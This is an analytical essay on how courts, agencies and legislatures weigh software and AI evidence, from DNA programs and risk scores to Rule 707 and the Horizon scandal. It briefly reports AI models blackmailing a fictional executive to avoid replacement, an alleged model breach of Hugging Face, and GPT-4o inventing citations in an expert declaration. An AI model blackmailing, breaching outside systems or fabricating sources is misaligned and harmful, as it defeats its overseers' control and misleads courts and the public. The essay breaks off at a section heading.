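STRmix is a weaker example than FST of the value of reading the code, and its history better supports running more tests. Early in the opinion, the judges wrote that analysts had discovered errors in STRmix after a court forced its makers to reveal the code, but they later accepted the prosecution's point that testing had exposed the errors first. They also wrote that the program had given false results in 60 cases, although a footnote cites a newspaper report that the old and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. In a published response, STRmix's makers disputed some of what outside groups had told the court (STRmix, 2021).

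The New Jersey court decided only that the defense should be able to look for errors before the trial judge ruled, not that TrueAllele was unreliable, and few courts have followed it. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele cases in which the two sides disputed disclosure of the source code, and judges refused to order it in 21. The legal test seemed to make little difference. Under the general acceptance test, state courts refused in 12 cases and ordered disclosure in one; state courts using the Daubert factors refused in all three. The three orders for disclosure came from New Jersey, Virginia and a federal court in Pennsylvania, where the defense could point to errors that reviewers had found in similar software.

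The survey covers only one product, and its 21 refusals are not independent judgments because judges copy one another. It also leaves out United States v. Anderson, a federal case that would bring the count to 22 refusals in 25.

### Can a company validate its own software?

A federal appeals court considered this question when it reviewed a ruling against STRmix. Police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate, and prosecutors used STRmix to connect Gissantaner to the pistol, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge appointed two experts, who both thought STRmix was reliable in general but disagreed about whether it was reliable for this sample. According to a Duke Law (2020) post by a scholar who had signed a brief in the case, she excluded the evidence mainly because she thought the Michigan State Police laboratory had not properly tested the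 software on mixtures this complex.

In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision (Sutton, 2021). It found that the trial judge had given too much weight to the risk of letting developers test their own product. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had been published on STRmix, and peer review does not require authors to be independent of the developer. The court also found that the state laboratory and the FBI had both validated the software internally. It left any remaining doubts about the testing for the jury to weigh.

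A court can still exclude the evidence if a laboratory skips this internal testing. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA* describes a 2016 New York murder prosecution in which John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, told the judge that he recommended in-house validation, which the laboratory had not done. The judge excluded the STRmix result. Perlin, who sells the rival program TrueAllele, had argued that Buckleton set the cutoff for faint signals too high and so ignored data that might have cleared the defendant, Nick Hillary. Perlin had a commercial interest in this complaint, but an outsider could test it by running STRmix at both settings.

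The Third Circuit considered TrueAllele itself in March 2026. Pennsylvania police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID. Their laboratory could not determine whether the mixed DNA on the gun included his, so they sent the data to Cybergenetics, which reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. After a two-day hearing, with Perlin on one side and two defense experts on the other, the trial judge ruled the evidence admissible. In *United States v. Anderson*, Bove (2026) agreed, writing for the court that TrueAllele was "reliable enough" and going through the Daubert factors one by one.

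Bove pointed out that anyone can make a mixture from known DNA and check whether TrueAllele misses a person who is in it or implicates one who isn't. The defense had the program's algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test. Cybergenetics had also run the case data through five programs made by others and got similar ratios. Bove saw no need for the source code because the defense could test the program without it.

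One defense expert had already examined TrueAllele's code in another case, under a court order that kept it confidential. At Anderson's hearing, the expert did not identify any specific flaw from that review, and Anderson's lawyers had not asked the other court to relax the order. The defense instead cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, without linking it to TrueAllele. At that rate, a program of 170,000 lines would contain about a thousand errors, though most might be harmless. Bove treated the figure as speculation.

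The government's error figures included a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000, from a 2014 study that Perlin conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory. Perlin estimated that people doing the comparison by hand were wrong 2 to 6 percent of the time. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, he estimated the chance of a false positive at about 1 in 146 trillion. Nobody has run anywhere near 146 trillion tests, so this last figure must be extrapolated from a model. It can't account for every error, such as a technician mislabeling a sample, and the chance of contamination or an undiscovered bug is probably much higher than 1 in 146 trillion.

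The government presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and Perlin had helped write seven of the eight. The New Jersey judges had treated nearly the same record as a serious weakness. This mattered little to Bove, because anonymous, independent scientists had reviewed the papers before publication. Such review catches some mistakes, but a journal's reviewers usually check the manuscript without repeating the experiment, so they are a poor substitute for a second team with its own samples. In a 2024 report, the National Institute of Standards and Technology still noted a lack of public data for an independent assessment of such software. Bove answered that Daubert had never required additional outside review.

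The two courts also disagreed about whose acceptance counts. The Pickett court counted computer scientists, because a sound genetic theory can still run on faulty code. The Third Circuit counted only specialists in forensic DNA, and Bove worried that any other rule would have no natural limit, since nearly every science now uses software. That concern is fair for spreadsheets and laboratory instruments, but less convincing for a program whose output is all of the evidence and can't be checked by hand. In New Jersey, Lemieux (2025) has since also rejected a challenge to STRmix in *State v. Caneiro*, refusing after a hearing to exclude results from two versions of the program.

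### Breath tests, location reports, risk scores and enhanced video

New Jersey's willingness to open up source code began with a drunk-driving case, State v. Chun (2008). The state's highest court had ordered the maker of a breath-testing machine, the Alcotest 7110, to give its code to independent reviewers, who found significant errors, including one that could produce a wrong result when an officer took a third breath sample. The court still accepted the machine, on condition that the state made corrections. Judges could be fairly confident in doing so because a breath reading, unlike a likelihood ratio, can be compared with a true value, since a laboratory can measure the alcohol in the same person's blood.

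Judges in Ohio and New York have each excluded a report from Cybercheck, a program that its makers said could search public internet data and place a suspect's devices near a crime scene. The Ohio judge did so after the founder, Adam Mosher, refused to disclose how the program reached its results. The New York judge did so because prosecutors had not shown that the method was reliable or well accepted. TrueAllele's code was secret too, but Cybergenetics had published its method and let people run the program on mixtures with known contributors. Cybercheck's critics had neither the method nor a set of known cases, so they couldn't design a fair test.

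In State v. Loomis (2016), a judge mentioned scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. COMPAS had rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending on all three of its scales, and the company that made it kept the formula secret. Cen and colleagues explain that Wisconsin's highest court found no violation of due process, because Loomis could check the personal information that went into the scores and studies from other states had found COMPAS reasonably accurate. The court admitted that nobody had finished validating the program on people in Wisconsin, and it required future reports to carry a written warning about this and about the secrecy. Judges need to know how much to discount a score for the warning to help, and the warning doesn't include that information.

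State v. Puloka (2024) is the best-known American ruling on AI-enhanced video. Joshua Puloka, charged with three murders outside a bar in Washington State, claimed self-defense and offered a cellphone video that an expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version because specialists in forensic video had not accepted or peer-reviewed the technique and couldn't reproduce its results. The software had also added detail that the camera never recorded, and McCullough feared that jurors would mistake this detail for part of the recording.

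A single person's case is often not enough to show that a system is faulty. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud without human review. The state's auditor later examined more than 22,000 of these accusations and concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud, according to Cen and colleagues. Establishing that error rate required an official with access to thousands of files, because each claimant knew only that one accusation was wrong.

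### Proposed Federal Rule 707

Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but a lawyer might avoid that requirement by offering a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output if it would be subject to Rule 702 when presented by a witness. The rule-makers gave the example of a malpractice case in which one side offers an AI diagnostic report to prove that a doctor missed something. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

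According to the law firm Proskauer, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment. The Justice Department, which dissented, thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the draft addressed a problem that had not yet arisen. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the term "machine-generated" could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. Other critics said that hiring experts to analyze AI systems would favor rich litigants, or that lawyers would use the rule to delay cases.

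Some commenters thought the draft too narrow because it applied only when the party offering the evidence acknowledged that a machine had produced it, which would not help a judge faced with a suspected deepfake. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, an article on a directory site for expert witnesses, reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The New York City Bar Association thought there was a gap, because the ordinary rules for authenticating evidence do not catch hidden errors or bias in an algorithm. But it preferred to handle machine evidence through existing rules on what the two sides must disclose to each other before trial.

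In June 2026 the committee that oversees the federal court rules did not go ahead with the draft and sent it back for revision and further study. The evidence committee arranged to question technical experts and practicing lawyers at a small conference on October 15, 2026. It has had trouble defining "machine-generated", similar to its earlier trouble with "forensic". A definition broad enough to cover the worrying cases also covers a great deal of evidence that nobody disputes.

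Rule 707 would not have changed the result in Anderson, where an expert presented the software's output and the government already had to satisfy Rule 702. The rule would matter most when there is no expert witness to question. Even then, the judge would apply the same test that TrueAllele passed, although its code was secret and its own developers had written most of the studies supporting it.

### England's presumption and the Post Office

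English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a 1984 statute required anyone who submitted a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that this requirement had become impractical as computers grew more complex. Parliament repealed it, and courts returned to an older presumption about mechanical instruments.

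Because of the presumption, prosecutors don't have to call an engineer to vouch for every phone bill. Its weakness is that the system's owner is usually the one best able to find evidence of a fault. The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, won more than 900 convictions over the next 15 years or so.

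Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that she could not explain the shortfall in her accounts. Her expert had sought more information about faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions at once.

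The presumption was only part of the cause. Evidence of a fault can rebut it, and the Post Office had a separate duty to disclose such evidence. But as long as the Post Office kept quiet about known faults, defendants had little evidence to challenge the presumption with.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the rule. It suggested excluding routine material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings from the reform, so England faces the same problem of definition that held up Rule 707.

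### What courts let pass

American and English courts are closer in practice than their rules suggest. In Anderson, the government had to prove that TrueAllele was reliable. Once it had produced its studies, though, the defense had to identify a specific fault, and Bove would not order disclosure of the code that defense experts wanted to search for one. The government had at least offered tests with known answers, which the Post Office did not have to do.

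Courts have tended to exclude software evidence that outsiders could not check. Cybercheck's method was secret, forensic video specialists could not reproduce the video enhancement in the Puloka case, and the laboratory in the Hillary case had not tested STRmix on its own samples. Courts have been much more lenient when some outside test was possible, admitting results from secret code, accepting studies by people who profit from the product, and leaving disputes about an analyst's settings to cross-examination.

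By this standard, the April workshop for House members, which used unnamed models, looks more like Cybercheck than TrueAllele. A company that let independent testers query a named version of its model would satisfy much of what Bove asked for, even without releasing the model's inner workings. Cen and colleagues suggest that courts be open about accepting substitutes for fuller access. A judge would first decide the least access a party needs to test its claim, then let the other side propose a substitute, such as a secure computer or a neutral expert, provided it could still reveal a fault.

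The courts' leniency depends heavily on cross-examination, which in many cases never takes place. The rulings against Anderson and Chubbs left the software's weaknesses to be examined at trial, but Anderson then pleaded guilty and Chubbs pleaded no contest. No jury heard either man's lawyers question Perlin about his studies, and the software received no further real examination in either case.

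## What standards of evidence already bind legislatures and agencies?

Congress applies no rules of evidence to itself, so a member can vote for a bill because of a study that no court would admit. State legislatures have much the same freedom. Courts look closely at the evidence behind a statute only when someone claims it violates a constitutional right. Federal agencies have less freedom, because people affected by a regulation can ask a court to examine the agency's reasons.

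### Legislative facts

In 1942 Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, divided the facts that officials decide into two kinds. Adjudicative facts concern particular people and events, such as whether a driver ran a red light. Legislative facts are the general facts that inform a law or policy, such as how many crashes red-light cameras prevent. Whether OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face is an adjudicative fact, and whether such models tend to attack outside systems is a legislative one.

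The Supreme Court has long distinguished decisions about particular people from general rules. In 1908 it held that Denver had to give property owners a hearing before charging each of them for paving a street. In 1915 it held that Colorado could raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that officials can't hear everyone affected by a general rule, and that citizens protect themselves through their power over the people who make it. Judges have similar latitude with general facts. Federal Rule of Evidence 201 limits which adjudicative facts, meaning facts about the particular case, a judge may accept without proof. It doesn't cover legislative facts, the general facts that inform law and policy, so a judge can read about them independently.

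This explains why a legislature doesn't hold a trial before it acts, but general facts are no easier to prove than specific ones. Good server logs can establish that one break-in happened, whereas a claim about how models tend to behave needs many observations and some reason to think they are typical. Some laws depend on both general and specific facts. If a statute let the government shut down dangerous models, an official would eventually have to decide whether a particular company's model was dangerous, and the company would then have a much stronger claim to a hearing.

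### Checks on what Congress hears

Under the false-statements law, a witness who knowingly lies to a congressional committee about something important commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even without taking an oath. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to two committees about a proposed tower in Moscow. The law doesn't cover an honest researcher who presents a bad experiment, or a company that runs a hundred tests and accurately describes only the three most alarming. In Congress, it also applies mostly to committee investigations and reviews, so a prosecutor might have trouble applying it to an informal demonstration.

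House rules call for private witnesses at hearings to disclose related grants and contracts from the federal government and payments from foreign governments. Members would therefore learn that an AI company testifying about its model also sells to a federal agency, but not necessarily which private donor paid for a researcher's study. The rule also doesn't cover closed briefings, where members saw both the stripped models and Claude Mythos.

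Hostile questions may be a better check because they can expose an honest mistake. The minority party on a House committee may call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings, and every member may ask questions. But each member usually gets five minutes, and many spend part of it on a speech. A trial lawyer who cross-examines an expert, by contrast, has normally read the expert's report and can keep asking until the expert answers.

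Courts require little evidence for ordinary economic laws. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislature may act on reasonable speculation, without data. A law requiring AI companies to test their models before release would probably get this lenient treatment. A law requiring them to publish their views about a model's dangers might not, because companies could object that the government was compelling them to speak.

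### Agencies have to give reasons

An agency can make rules only on subjects that Congress has assigned to it. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must decide whether an agency had the authority to make a rule before they ask whether the rule is reasonable, so even excellent evidence of a danger can't make up for a lack of authority.

If the agency does have the power, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a court set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." The leading case on this test concerns a 1977 federal rule that required carmakers to install either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. Regulators estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and they expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly of a type that people could easily detach permanently. The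 National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that it could no longer count on even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and repealed the whole requirement.

White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Supreme Court that the federal auto safety agency had not justified repealing its requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." A court will normally reject a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or gave an explanation that is implausible or contradicts the evidence. The auto safety agency still believed that airbags worked, but it had never considered requiring them alone. Its lawyers later offered reasons against such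 a requirement, but the Court would consider only the reasons the agency had given at the time of the repeal.

The justices were more divided about the belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary belts. But many of those drivers had chosen to buy the belts, and their cars would not start unless the belt was fastened. The agency doubted that the results would apply to other drivers, and White accepted that this judgment belonged to the agency's experts. Five justices still held that the agency had not adequately explained its decision merely by invoking "substantial uncertainty", and that it had overlooked inertia, since an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it.

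An agency could make the same judgment about a laboratory experiment in which an AI model misbehaves, finding that the conditions were too unlike ordinary use. A court would probably defer to that finding if the agency explained it, but the agency couldn't rely on scientific uncertainty alone.

The Court also held that an agency repealing a safety rule faces the same test as an agency issuing one. Justice William Rehnquist, whose partial dissent Pierce (2026) quotes, thought the agency had adequately explained its decision on detachable belts. He added that a change of administration is a legitimate reason to reconsider a rule's costs and benefits. A new president may value safety and cost differently, which can justify reconsidering the rule, but the election doesn't change how many drivers will leave their belts attached.

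Congress sometimes tells courts to apply a second test, under which a rule must be supported by "substantial evidence." The Supreme Court has long defined this as evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, which is less demanding than the phrase sounds. In Biestek v. Berryhill (2019), a dispute over disability benefits, an expert estimated how many jobs a former construction worker could still do, but declined to hand over the confidential surveys behind the figures. The Court held, 6–3, that such testimony can still count as substantial evidence. Some judges see no real difference between this test and the arbitrary-and-capricious test when the only question is how much factual support a rule needs. Others, especially in the Fifth Circuit, have applied the substantial-evidence test more strictly.

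### How much risk is enough?

Two cases about toxic substances, decided four years apart, are still the best guide to how certain an agency must be before it acts. In the later one, *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rule cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise. Justice Stevens, writing the main opinion, rejected that approach and said OSHA had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk" of serious harm.

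In the opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor significant. OSHA didn't have to calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty. It could also use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, even if that risked protecting workers too much.

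OSHA may have had enough evidence but not used it properly. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers, which is far closer to the Court's example of one in a thousand than to its example of one in a billion. OSHA refused to rely on the estimate because it thought the true toll was higher, but it never made its own finding about the size of the risk. It later did the analysis and reissued the 1-part-per-million limit in 1987.

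Only three of the nine justices joined the passage that put the burden of proof on OSHA, although later courts have followed the significant-risk requirement. The passage also interprets only one statute. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress has sometimes required the regulated party to prove that a substance is safe. Congress could do the same for AI models, and Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed roughly that.

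Congress wrote a more cautious standard into the Clean Air Act, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years. Nobody disputed that lead was poisonous in large amounts or that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate old paint, so researchers could not isolate the harm from gasoline. Nor could they ethically dose people with lead to measure it.

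The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) upheld the EPA's rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a person can be in danger without coming to harm, so a law against endangerment must allow officials to act before harm occurs. It contrasted this standard with another section of the same act, which required an "adverse effect" on health. The EPA did not need one decisive study, because many inconclusive studies that support the same conclusion can together make it likely. The dissenters thought that only past harm could convincingly prove future harm.

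The majority also held that the more serious the harm, the lower the probability an agency has to show. Taken literally, this means a 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths would justify the same response as a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, since each amounts to ten expected deaths. This reasoning becomes dangerous when billions of lives are at stake, because almost any probability above zero would then seem to justify almost any rule, and small probabilities are easy to make up.

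The D.C. Circuit allowed agencies to extrapolate from imperfect data and draw conclusions from trends, but not to act on "hunches or wild guesses." It also noted approvingly that the EPA had chosen a gradual reduction instead of an immediate ban. Under this standard, an agency that relied on a possible AI catastrophe would not have to wait for it to happen, but would still have to explain where its estimate came from.

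The EPA turned out to be right about lead. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded gasoline fell, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third. This shows the harm that the dissenters' approach could have allowed, but it doesn't prove that Ethyl set the right standard, because an agency can guess correctly on poor evidence.

### Predictions and thin data

Courts defer most to agencies that have to predict something nobody can yet test. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to its licensing boards to assume that buried waste from nuclear power plants would never leak, although no permanent burial site existed. The commission's staff had estimated, for example, that a meteor big enough to damage a repository would hit a given square kilometer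 once in 50 trillion years. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption and said that judges should be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

That phrase is often quoted, but the circumstances favored the commission. It had disclosed the main uncertainties, including the chance that water or people would get into the site. It used the assumption only for one entry in a table for licensing plants, and it deliberately overestimated leaks elsewhere in the table. Nobody in the case seriously disputed that a leak-free site was the most likely outcome. An agency that hid its uncertainties, or based a rule entirely on a guess about AI, could expect less deference. Deference also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. More than forty years later, the country still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants.

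In the same year, a different court rejected a rule because the data were insufficient. Urea-formaldehyde foam was a popular insulation that installers pumped into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde gas. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) banned the foam from homes and schools in 1982. According to CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, the commission voted 4–1 after studying data that linked the gas to cancer in rats and mice and receiving many complaints from residents.

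In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down the commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation for lack of substantial evidence. The commission had measured formaldehyde in more than a thousand homes, but many of the owners had complained, so levels were probably higher than in a typical house. Its estimate of cancer risk came largely from one experiment in which 240 rats breathed a high dose. The judges thought that 20 more or 20 fewer rats with tumors would have greatly changed the estimate.

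The first criticism is hard to answer. Complaints can show that a problem exists, but a sample of people who complained will make it look more common than it is. The same is true of AI incidents that users choose to report. The second criticism is weaker, since 240 animals is a respectable number for a toxicology experiment. The commission asked for a rehearing and cited "several significant factual and legal errors" in the ruling. The Solicitor General declined to take the case to the Supreme Court, but told the commission that he did not question the merit of its ban. In 2004 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in people. That supports the commission's view of the rat data, though it doesn't show how dangerous the foam was at the formaldehyde levels found in an ordinary home.

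The Supreme Court took a more relaxed view of missing data in FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project (2021). The Federal Communications Commission had loosened its limits on how many newspapers and broadcast stations one company could own in the same market, predicting that this would not reduce the number of stations owned by women and minorities. A lower court found the evidence for that prediction too weak, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the commission had asked for data, received little, and reasonably explained why it read the available figures differently from its critics. The law does not generally require an agency to carry out its own studies.

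The quality of the data alone does not easily explain why Gulf South and Prometheus came out differently. The formaldehyde evidence was arguably better than the data on station ownership. But the formaldehyde statute required substantial evidence, and the commission had claimed a fairly precise estimate of cancer risk, which gave the judges a specific claim to attack. The communications regulators made a modest prediction and admitted that their data were incomplete. An AI regulator with a few dozen incidents might do better in court by stating that the sample is small than by calculating a rate from it.

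### The Information Quality Act and "gold standard" science

Two other sets of requirements apply to the science that agencies use and publish. Congress passed the Information Quality Act in December 2000 as a short passage in a large spending bill. The act directed the White House budget office to issue guidelines on the quality, objectivity, usefulness and integrity of the information that agencies release. Agencies must also let affected people ask for corrections.

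The budget office's 2002 guidelines set a stricter standard for "influential" scientific information, meaning information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or private decisions. Qualified outsiders should be able to reanalyze the data and get much the same result. If an agency can't release the data because of trade secrets or privacy, it should check the results especially carefully and explain what it did. A federal report on the dangers of a particular AI model would probably count as influential, even if much of its evidence came from the company that made the model.

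The Information Quality Act is hard to enforce. The Salt Institute, a trade group, sued under it for the data behind federal advice to eat less salt. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected the suit, holding that the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. In practice, the agency that published a claim usually decides whether it was wrong.

President Trump's executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science," signed on May 23, 2025, goes further by telling agencies to use science that is reproducible, open about its errors and uncertainty, based on hypotheses that a test could disprove, and reviewed by people with no stake in the result. It also tells them to publish the data, analyses and models behind influential findings, as far as the law allows. These requirements resemble the Daubert factors, and few scientists would object to them individually.

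Many did object to who would enforce the order's standards. Each agency handles alleged violations under a senior official chosen by the agency's head. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that political appointees could use this power to discard inconvenient research. Like most executive orders, the order gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

Another provision of the order, which matters more for AI, directs agencies not to rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. This is a sensible rule against always assuming the worst, but it is in tension with Ethyl, which allows an agency to act on a low probability if the harm would be grave enough. A president can't cancel a statute by executive order, so an agency carrying out a precautionary law would still have to follow it.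 But where Congress has left the choice open, an official could cite the order to justify giving little attention to unlikely catastrophes.

### When a law restricts speech

A court reviewing a statute usually accepts the legislature's view of the facts. The main exception is a law that burdens a constitutional right, and the cases most relevant to AI concern free speech. The government has to provide the strongest evidence when it restricts speech because of its content.

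In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had relied on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and others, which found a link between playing violent games and aggressive behavior. In one, children who had just played a violent game chose to make louder noises than children who had played a nonviolent one. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that most of the studies showed correlation and did not establish that games cause aggression. Children who are already aggressive may simply prefer violent games. The effects were also small, and Anderson had acknowledged finding similar ones from cartoons, which California had not restricted.

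California had argued that a legislature may draw its own conclusions from competing studies, an idea it took from Turner Broadcasting v. FCC. That case concerned a 1992 law that required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, which Congress feared would otherwise lose viewers and close. In 1994 the Supreme Court sent the case back for better evidence that this danger was real, and the two sides spent about 18 months assembling a large record. The Court upheld the law 5–4 in 1997. It required only that Congress draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, even if other people could reasonably draw different ones.

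Scalia answered that Turner's test applied only to laws that do not single out speech by its content, so California could not use it. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in Brown, thought the studies and the views of medical associations were strong enough that judges should defer to elected legislators. He and the majority considered largely the same research and differed mostly over how much doubt the law allowed.

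In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States. Congress worried that China's government could obtain data about the app's roughly 170 million American users. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to use the app for this because it had better ways to spy. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, but applied a more lenient standard of review because the concern about data was unrelated to what people said on the app. On this question of national security, it accepted the government's informed forecast without proof that the harm had already happened. It did not consider the secret evidence the government had submitted.

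California lost in Brown even though it had laboratory experiments. The federal government won in TikTok with mainly a forecast, though the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. The evidence needed to defend an AI bill therefore depends on what the bill restricts. A requirement that companies protect their models from theft would probably face lenient review, and a plausible forecast might be enough. A ban on models discussing certain subjects could face the test from Brown if courts decide that a model's answers count as protected speech.

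### Invented sources in Kohls v. Ellison

Minnesota passed a law in 2023 against spreading deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) to influence an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it as a violation of free speech and asked a federal judge to block it during the case. To defend the law, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted statements from two experts on misinformation, including Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford. *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (Riper and Shah, 2025) quotes Hancock as writing that deepfakes could present false stories "that are difficult to refute."

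Two of the academic articles that Hancock cited did not exist, and a third citation named the wrong authors. Hancock had asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn bullet points into paragraphs, and had left "[cite]" in the text as a reminder to add sources later. The model inserted invented sources there (Dechert, 2024). The attorney general's office did not know about the invented sources until the plaintiffs alleged that the statement contained fabricated material.

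On January 10, 2025, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's statement and refused to let the state submit a corrected one. She assessed each expert's competence, personal knowledge and credibility rather than carrying out a full Daubert analysis, because courts must decide requests to temporarily block a law quickly and on incomplete evidence. Provinzino accepted that Hancock was qualified and had made an honest mistake, but wrote that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court." He had signed the statement under penalty of perjury without using the software he normally used to check citations in his academic articles.

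The exclusion makes sense even though Hancock stood by the substance of the statement and the invented articles don't show that he was wrong about deepfakes. A judge who isn't a specialist can't repeat the research and has to trust that the citations refer to real studies. If some of them don't, the judge has little reason to accept the rest on the expert's word.

Judge Provinzino admitted the statement of the other expert, Jevin West of the University of Washington, mainly as general background on deepfakes and their effects. The plaintiffs objected that the statement was too general and that West had dismissed the idea of regulating misinformation in a book he co-wrote in 2020. The judge found that they had quoted the book selectively, since the same paragraph also gave an argument for regulation. She added that an expert on such a fast-moving subject could reasonably have changed views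 in four years.

Provinzino refused to block Minnesota's law on the same day that the state lost Hancock's testimony. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case page from the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that an appeals court agreed in February 2026 and that they asked for a rehearing in March. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson lost because she had waited 16 months to ask for an order blocking the law. Her delay has no bearing on whether deepfakes sway elections, so the ruling does not endorse the state's evidence.

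Some expert reports still contain invented citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal court in Tacoma excluded another expert for this reason. In Kohls, the opponents had a reason to look up the articles because they wanted to win the lawsuit. If Hancock had given the same text to a legislative committee before the vote, the mistake would not have been a crime, and perhaps nobody would have noticed it.

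| Proceeding | Legal test for the evidence | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearing or briefing | None, apart from penalties for knowing falsehoods | Committee members; prosecutors if someone lies |
| Ordinary economic statute | Any reasonable basis, which may be speculation | Courts, very leniently |
| Statute that burdens speech without targeting its content | Reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, with extra deference on national security | Courts |
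| Statute that restricts speech because of its content | Strong proof of a real problem, including a direct causal link to the harm | Courts, strictly |
| Agency rule under the usual test | Relevant data and a rational explanation | Federal courts |
| Agency rule under a substantial-evidence statute | Evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate | Federal courts, some more strictly than others |
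| Scientific information that an agency publishes | Objective and, if influential, reproducible (Information Quality Act guidelines) | Usually the agency itself |
| Science that an agency uses in decisions | Reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest (2025 executive order) | A senior official at the agency |
| Request to block a law temporarily | The expert's competence, personal knowledge and credibility | The trial judge |
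| Expert testimony at a federal trial | Rule 702 and the Daubert factors | The trial judge, then an appeals court |

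## Does a staged experiment show what a model would do in real use?

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Members of a House committee asked about it within days. The first Daubert factor is whether anyone can test the expert's claim. Anthropic released the code, so outsiders can rerun the experiment. But a claim is testable only if some possible result would count against it, and people have used the experiment to support several different claims.

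### How the blackmail experiment worked

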